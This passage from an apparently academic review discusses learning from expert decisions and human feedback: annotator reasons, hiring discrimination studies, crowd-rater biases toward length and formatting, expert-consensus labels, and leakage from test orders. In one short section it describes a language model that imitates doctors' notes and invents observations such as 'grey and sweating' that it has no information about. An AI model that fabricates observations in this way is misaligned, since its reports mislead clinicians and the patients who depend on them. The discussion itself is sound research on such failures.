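This does not remove all the ambiguity. The network that produces *φ* has to learn what "large" looks like, and if every large box in training is red, it could represent redness in that part of *φ* instead. To separate the two, it needs examples of large objects that aren't red or red objects that aren't large. Using the same reasons across several tasks, as Hwang and colleagues do, could provide them.

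Tests on simulated robots compared the method with a model trained without reasons and a version of Peng and colleagues' 2024 method. When conditions changed, for example when the boxes swapped colours, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as these alternatives. On new tasks, robots trained with its rewards performed up to twice as well. Both ratios are best cases, and the first may look large partly because a model that relies on colour can do worse than chance once the colours are swapped.

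In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators give similar feedback on language models' answers. They read two answers to the same question and highlight what they like and dislike in each. They can mark the same passage both ways, for instance if they like its content but not its style. They then explain what they liked or disliked about each answer as a whole, and only then choose between the two. Marking before choosing should make annotators less likely to mark only what supports their choice, though they may already have a favourite by then.

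These marks also separate the good and bad parts of the winning answer. An answer may win even if it has a false sentence, and a model that learns only from the choice may learn to imitate that sentence too. A researcher could check whether a reward model has learned from the red marks by correcting the false sentence, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged, and seeing whether the score rises.

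## What if experts use the wrong information, or information that no record contains?

Training a model on an expert's traces assumes that the expert used relevant information and that the record contains it. But an employer may put an application aside because of the applicant's name, and a doctor may admit a patient because of something nobody wrote down.

### Names and faces

In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014) measured how an applicant's name affects what people go on to read. They sent applications from fictitious people to real landlords and employers, who did not know they were in a study. Each email gave the applicant's name and a link to a personal web page or résumé. The researchers used a hidden number in the link to see who had opened it. The table covers 762 Czech landlords, 274 Czech employers and 745 German employers.

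| Recipients | Applicant's name | Opened the link | Invited the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech landlords | Majority | 33% | 72% |
| Czech landlords | Asian or Roma | 41% | 49% |
| Czech employers | Majority | 63% | 14% |
| Czech employers | Asian | 47% | 5% |
| Czech employers | Roma | 66% | 8% |
| German employers | Majority | 81% | not measured |
| German employers | Turkish | 75% | not measured |

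Landlords read more about minority applicants but invited fewer of them, so attention is not a sign of favour. Bartoš and colleagues explain that reading takes effort, so people read further when it could change their decision. Employers reject most applicants and read more about the promising ones, while landlords accept most and read more about those they might refuse.

In their model, a person's estimate of an applicant combines a belief about the group with what the application shows:

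estimate = (1 − *w*) × group average + *w* × what the application shows

The more carefully the person reads, the higher the weight *w*. Suppose an employer interviews anyone with an estimate above 60, and believes that majority applicants average 50 and minority applicants 40. Two résumés, one from each group, both point to 75. At *w* = 0.5, the estimates are 62.5 and 57.5, so only the majority applicant gets an interview. If the employer read the minority applicant's résumé more carefully, at *w* = 0.8, that estimate would be 68 and the applicant would get an interview too. The belief about the group therefore affects the decision both through how carefully the employer reads and directly through the estimate.

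The results fit this account only in part. Employers opened Roma applicants' résumés as often as majority applicants', although they invited fewer Roma applicants. The German gap in opening links could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). But the German links led to an error message by design, and 31% of employers then wrote to majority applicants to ask for the résumé, while 19% wrote to applicants with Turkish names. Landlords and employers also differ in ways other than how many applicants they accept.

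A log of opened documents would not list the applicant's name as a cue, because the name was in the email that everyone received. But a model trained on the Czech employers' logs to predict which résumés they want to see would learn to show fewer résumés from applicants with Asian names.

Judges may also respond to information that should not count. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) found that a model given only a defendant's police photograph could predict a good deal about whether the judge would detain that person. The judges may not have used the face itself, since a photograph may also reflect illness, exhaustion or clothing that they noticed in court. A model trained to imitate the judges could rely on the face whether or not they did.

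### What sways people who rate AI answers

Most preference data for language models comes from people with no expertise in the subject. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 crowd workers. The workers first said how much each of seven qualities, such as being factual, safe or creative, mattered to them, and then rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt.

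The survey had not asked about length, formatting or the language of refusals, but these were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as software measures of the seven qualities. People who gave a quality high priority favoured answers from models that other participants considered strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on the software measure of it. Some of the apparent gap between what people said they valued and what they rated highly may therefore come from poor measures, as with the wrong decision strategies in Morris and colleagues' study.

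Length counted for less in a worker's ratings when the worker had asked for brevity, in that conversation or a previous one. The workers' ranking of the seven qualities did not predict how much length counted. A researcher who wants to know whether length matters to someone should therefore ask about length specifically rather than rely on a general ranking.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for such features without choosing them in advance. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's numerical representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Among other preferences, they report that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing models, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without lowering general performance.

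Training on human feedback greatly amplifies a small skew towards longer answers in the data, according to earlier research described in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026).

Removing the influence of length is risky, however, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. A researcher could separate the effect of length from that of content by padding an answer without adding information and checking whether its rating rises.

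### Who should decide what is relevant?

A model can learn an expert's faults from a decision trace, especially when the trace records them well. If an employer reads less of some applicants' résumés, a model rewarded for searching as the employer did will learn to do the same. The researcher therefore needs evidence from outside the expert's behaviour about which cues are relevant.

One way to identify irrelevant cues is to use outcomes. If a cue does not help to predict job performance once the other cues are known, the researcher can mark it as irrelevant and penalise the model for relying on it. But an employer has no performance data on people it never hired, and the recorded outcome may be a poor measure of the real goal. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) cites a programme that used the cost of patients'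 care to predict who needed extra help. Black patients in the United States often cost less to treat than white patients with similar needs, so a model trained on cost could give priority to healthier white patients.

A second panel of experts can judge which information is relevant without seeing the original decision. It can also apply rules that can't be learned from outcomes, such as a ban on using race. But its members may share the first expert's beliefs, including biases they haven't noticed. Some of the physicians who judged cardiac patients were unaware of their own biases. A third option is to hide the cue from the expert. Bartoš and colleagues note that public employers in Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden have tried résumés without names, which prevents names from directly affecting the recorded decisions.

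De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts where they agree and from outcomes elsewhere. They tested this on 46,544 calls made between 2010 and 2014 to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county's model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, but many children at risk need a different kind of help.

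Only one worker handled each call, so the researchers had to estimate agreement indirectly. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and selected cases where it predicted one decision with at least 95% probability. A confident prediction could still reflect a single worker's habits, because workers on different shifts receive different calls. The researchers therefore calculated how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more, and dropped cases that depended on a few people. The label for training was then:

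- the workers' decision, if the case remained in the selected group
- the observed outcome, in all other cases

The combined model gave high priority to more cases where an investigator confirmed the report or the family received services than a model trained on outcomes alone did. It predicted removal from home about as well. The test covered only calls that workers had chosen to investigate, so it cannot show how well the model would do on the calls they dismissed.

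Agreement among experts also helps only when they don't all make the same mistake. The researchers simulated 20 experts deciding which emergency patients to prioritize, and gave the experts different biases against women. The figures are AUROCs.

| Simulated bias | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts refuse every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
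| All experts wrongly refuse 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All experts refuse every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The method largely ignored the first two biases because they did not make any decision near-certain. It copied the third, which looks the same in the data as sound professional consensus. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that no one can distinguish the two from decisions alone. Real experts rarely refuse everyone in a group, but the Plymouth doctors shared a tendency to overrate family history, which suggests that shared errors are not rare.

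### Testing whether an expert adds information

An expert may also know something relevant that the file omits. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this. If the expert has no useful information beyond the recorded inputs *X*, then among cases with the same *X*, the expert's decision *Ŷ* does not help predict the outcome *Y*.

To run the test, the researcher pairs cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible, and counts the expert's errors. They then swap the two decisions within each pair with probability one half, count the errors again, and repeat this many times. If the expert was only guessing within pairs, the real decisions should do no better than the swapped ones. So if the real decisions have fewer errors than almost all the swapped sets, the expert probably had information beyond the recorded inputs.

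Suppose two patients have the same recorded values, and the doctor admitted the one who later needed urgent treatment and sent home the one who did not. Swapping the decisions would create two errors. Pairs with the same outcome or the same decision contribute nothing, because a swap leaves the number of errors unchanged.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The recorded inputs, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, were the nine used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. Patients had an adverse outcome if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

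Among 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, 42 swaps would have increased errors and two would have reduced them. If the doctors had no extra information, each direction would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least this favourable to them would be about 1 in 18 billion.

The doctors added information even though they were less accurate than a simple rule, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed their contribution. They admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions matched the outcome 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have matched it 79% of the time. But that rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, while the doctors sent home only about 1% of them.

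The test does not identify the extra information. It might be how the patient looked, or something in another part of the hospital's record. Alur and colleagues mention blood-thinning drugs, which the score leaves out but a medication list may well include. The result therefore shows that nine inputs were too few, and the same test with the full record might find less extra information. But with hundreds of inputs, almost no two patients are alike, so pairing them no longer works well.

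A decision can also affect the outcome it is supposed to predict. Doctors may admit a patient and treat bleeding that would have stopped by itself at home, which would make the decision to admit look well informed. In these hospitals, specialists rather than emergency doctors decided on treatment, and the study counted people who had to return. Both facts reduce the problem, but Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for such effects.

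### Measuring what people leave unused

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, measure how much a piece of information could still improve someone's decisions. Let *R*(*V*) be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the information *V* and knows how it relates to the outcome. The value of a cue beyond a person's decisions *D* is:

*R*(cue and *D*) − *R*(*D*)

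Their example is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet loses 100 points, and carrying an umbrella when it doesn't rain loses 50. Suppose half of all days are cloudy, and it rains on 60% of cloudy days and never on clear ones. Without any information, the best policy is never to take the umbrella, which loses 30 points on average. Taking it only on cloudy days loses 10 on average. Knowing whether it is cloudy is therefore worth 20 points to a person who decides by tossing a coin, but nothing extra to a person who already goes by the clouds, because that person's decisions reveal whether it was cloudy.

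Some cues are useful only together, like the two test results for the doctor who requires both. Guo and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, which averages how much each cue adds to every combination of the other cues.

The researchers applied the method to an earlier experiment in which members of the public judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes, which are videos altered by a neural network. Participants gave a first answer, then saw a computer model's prediction and could revise their answer. The researchers considered seven features of each video, such as blurriness, darkness and a flickering face. The flickering face had the most unused value for people and the least for the model, because people had missed much of the useful information in it, while the model's predictions already reflected most of it. Seeing those predictions reduced the unused value for people, but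 much of it remained.

A low value does not prove that a person used the cue. If the ambulance cue and the laboratory result nearly always agree, a doctor's decisions will contain information about both, whichever one the doctor used. The method therefore cannot replace tests with altered cases, but it can show which neglected cues are worth pointing out to an expert.

The same formula can also measure the value of an expert's decisions beyond all the recorded cues. This value is how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the expert's unrecorded information, whereas Alur and colleagues' test shows only whether there is any.

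### Why imitation turns into guessing

Suppose 100 patients have identical files. The doctor sees that 40 of them are grey and sweating, and admits those 40. A model trained on the files and decisions cannot tell the patients apart, so its loss is lowest when it gives each a 40% probability of admission.

If the hospital admits patients only when the model's probability is above 50%, it sends all 100 home, including the 40 the doctor was worried about. If it admits each patient with a 40% chance, it will on average admit 16 of the 40 sick-looking patients and 24 of the other 60. These decisions match the doctor's 52% of the time. More patients of the same kind would make the 40% estimate more precise but would not improve any of the decisions.

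A language model trained on the doctor's notes can learn to invent observations. If 40 of the 100 notes give "grey and sweating" as the reason for admission, the model can lower its loss by writing those words for some patients, although it has no information about how any of them looked. Stated reasons are therefore safe to imitate only if the model receives the information they refer to.

Ratings of AI answers have similar gaps. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing language models, warns that people may favour an answer because it appeared faster. A reward model trained only on the texts would have to treat that preference as noise or link it to some feature of the faster model's writing.

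The best remedy is to record the missing cue, for example by adding a box for the patient's appearance to the form. Otherwise, the model can leave some cases to the expert. De-Arteaga and colleagues built a model that does this, giving no prediction where experts agree and concentrating on the rest. When information is missing, the model should instead handle the cases that can be decided from the file and leave the others to the expert.

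They also argue that when a model can predict experts' decisions almost perfectly from the file, those decisions do not depend on unrecorded information. That is true only if the file does not also predict the unrecorded cue. If nearly every patient with a certain laboratory value looks grey, a model can predict the doctor's decision from the value even though the doctor went by the patient's appearance. The model will be wrong at a hospital where that value and a grey appearance no longer occur together.

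### What a test order reveals

Records can also contain too much of the expert's judgment, and billing data are an example. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used billing data to predict deaths in hospital. Their model's AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full medical record.

They describe the two scores as close and conclude that even models with the full record may get much of their accuracy from clinicians' suspicions, which test orders reveal. But given one patient who died and one who survived, a model scoring 0.89 ranks the survivor as higher risk 11% of the time, compared with 5% for a model scoring 0.95. The full record therefore seems to have added a good deal. The comparison is rough, because the published model covered two hospitals and the billing data came from 973. Bills also include treatments, which may reflect a diagnosis rather than a suspicion.

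Even the time of a test can be informative. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were, on average, more likely to survive three years than patients with normal counts from tests done at unusual hours. Clinicians usually order a count in the middle of the night because they are worried about the patient.

Suppose a model estimates heart attack risk only from whether a doctor ordered a blood test for heart damage. Doctors order the test for 200 of 1,000 patients. Forty of the 200 are having a heart attack, as are eight of the other 800, so the model estimates a risk of 20% for patients with an order and 1% for those without. If a patient's result comes back normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack, but the model's estimate stays at 20%. If the hospital runs the model when patients arrive, before anyone has ordered a test, the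 estimate is 1% for every patient, although the true average is 4.8%.

The same applies to logs of what a doctor opened and for how long. These logs are safer as a training target than as an input, because a model that only learns to predict them can still run before the doctor has done anything. If researchers use them as inputs, they should include only events that will have happened by the time the model runs. A model trained on the logs alone is also a useful comparison. If a model given the full record does no better, its output may add nothing to what the doctor already suspects.

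A model of the doctor's suspicions can still be useful if its users know what it models. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest comparing it with a model that reads a scan directly. If the doctor's actions imply low risk but the scan model predicts high risk, either the doctor or the scan model has probably missed something, and the case is worth a second look.

### Should a model use only what experts use?

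One reason to restrict a model to the cues experts use is that experts can then check its reasoning. A doctor who learns that a prediction depends on a blood test can look at the test, but if the prediction depends on a pattern in the billing codes that no doctor has considered, the doctor can only accept or reject it. A cue that experts ignore is also more likely to be a shortcut, such as the hospital marks on an X-ray.

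The case against limiting a model to the information experts use is that experts neglect good cues. People got little from the flickering face, though the deepfake model used it well, and the nurses in Yang and Thompson's study seemed to give too little weight to a patient's level of consciousness. A model limited to what those people used would neglect the same cues. It would also help them less, since much of the value of a second opinion comes from noticing different things.

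A neglected cue belongs in a model if it still predicts the outcome in data from other sources, there is a plausible reason why it should, and no law or rule forbids its use. Predictive value alone is not enough. In Guo and colleagues' data, information about whether a video showed a person with dark skin would have improved the model's predictions more than people's. Skin colour is no sign that a video is fake, so this may reflect only which videos the dataset happened to contain.

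A loss that matches a model's attention to an expert's gaze discourages attention to everything the expert did not look at, including cues the expert should have noticed. The penalty that Ross and colleagues use applies only to inputs that someone has marked as irrelevant, so it can rule out the applicant's name and the ambulance while still letting the model use cues the expert missed.
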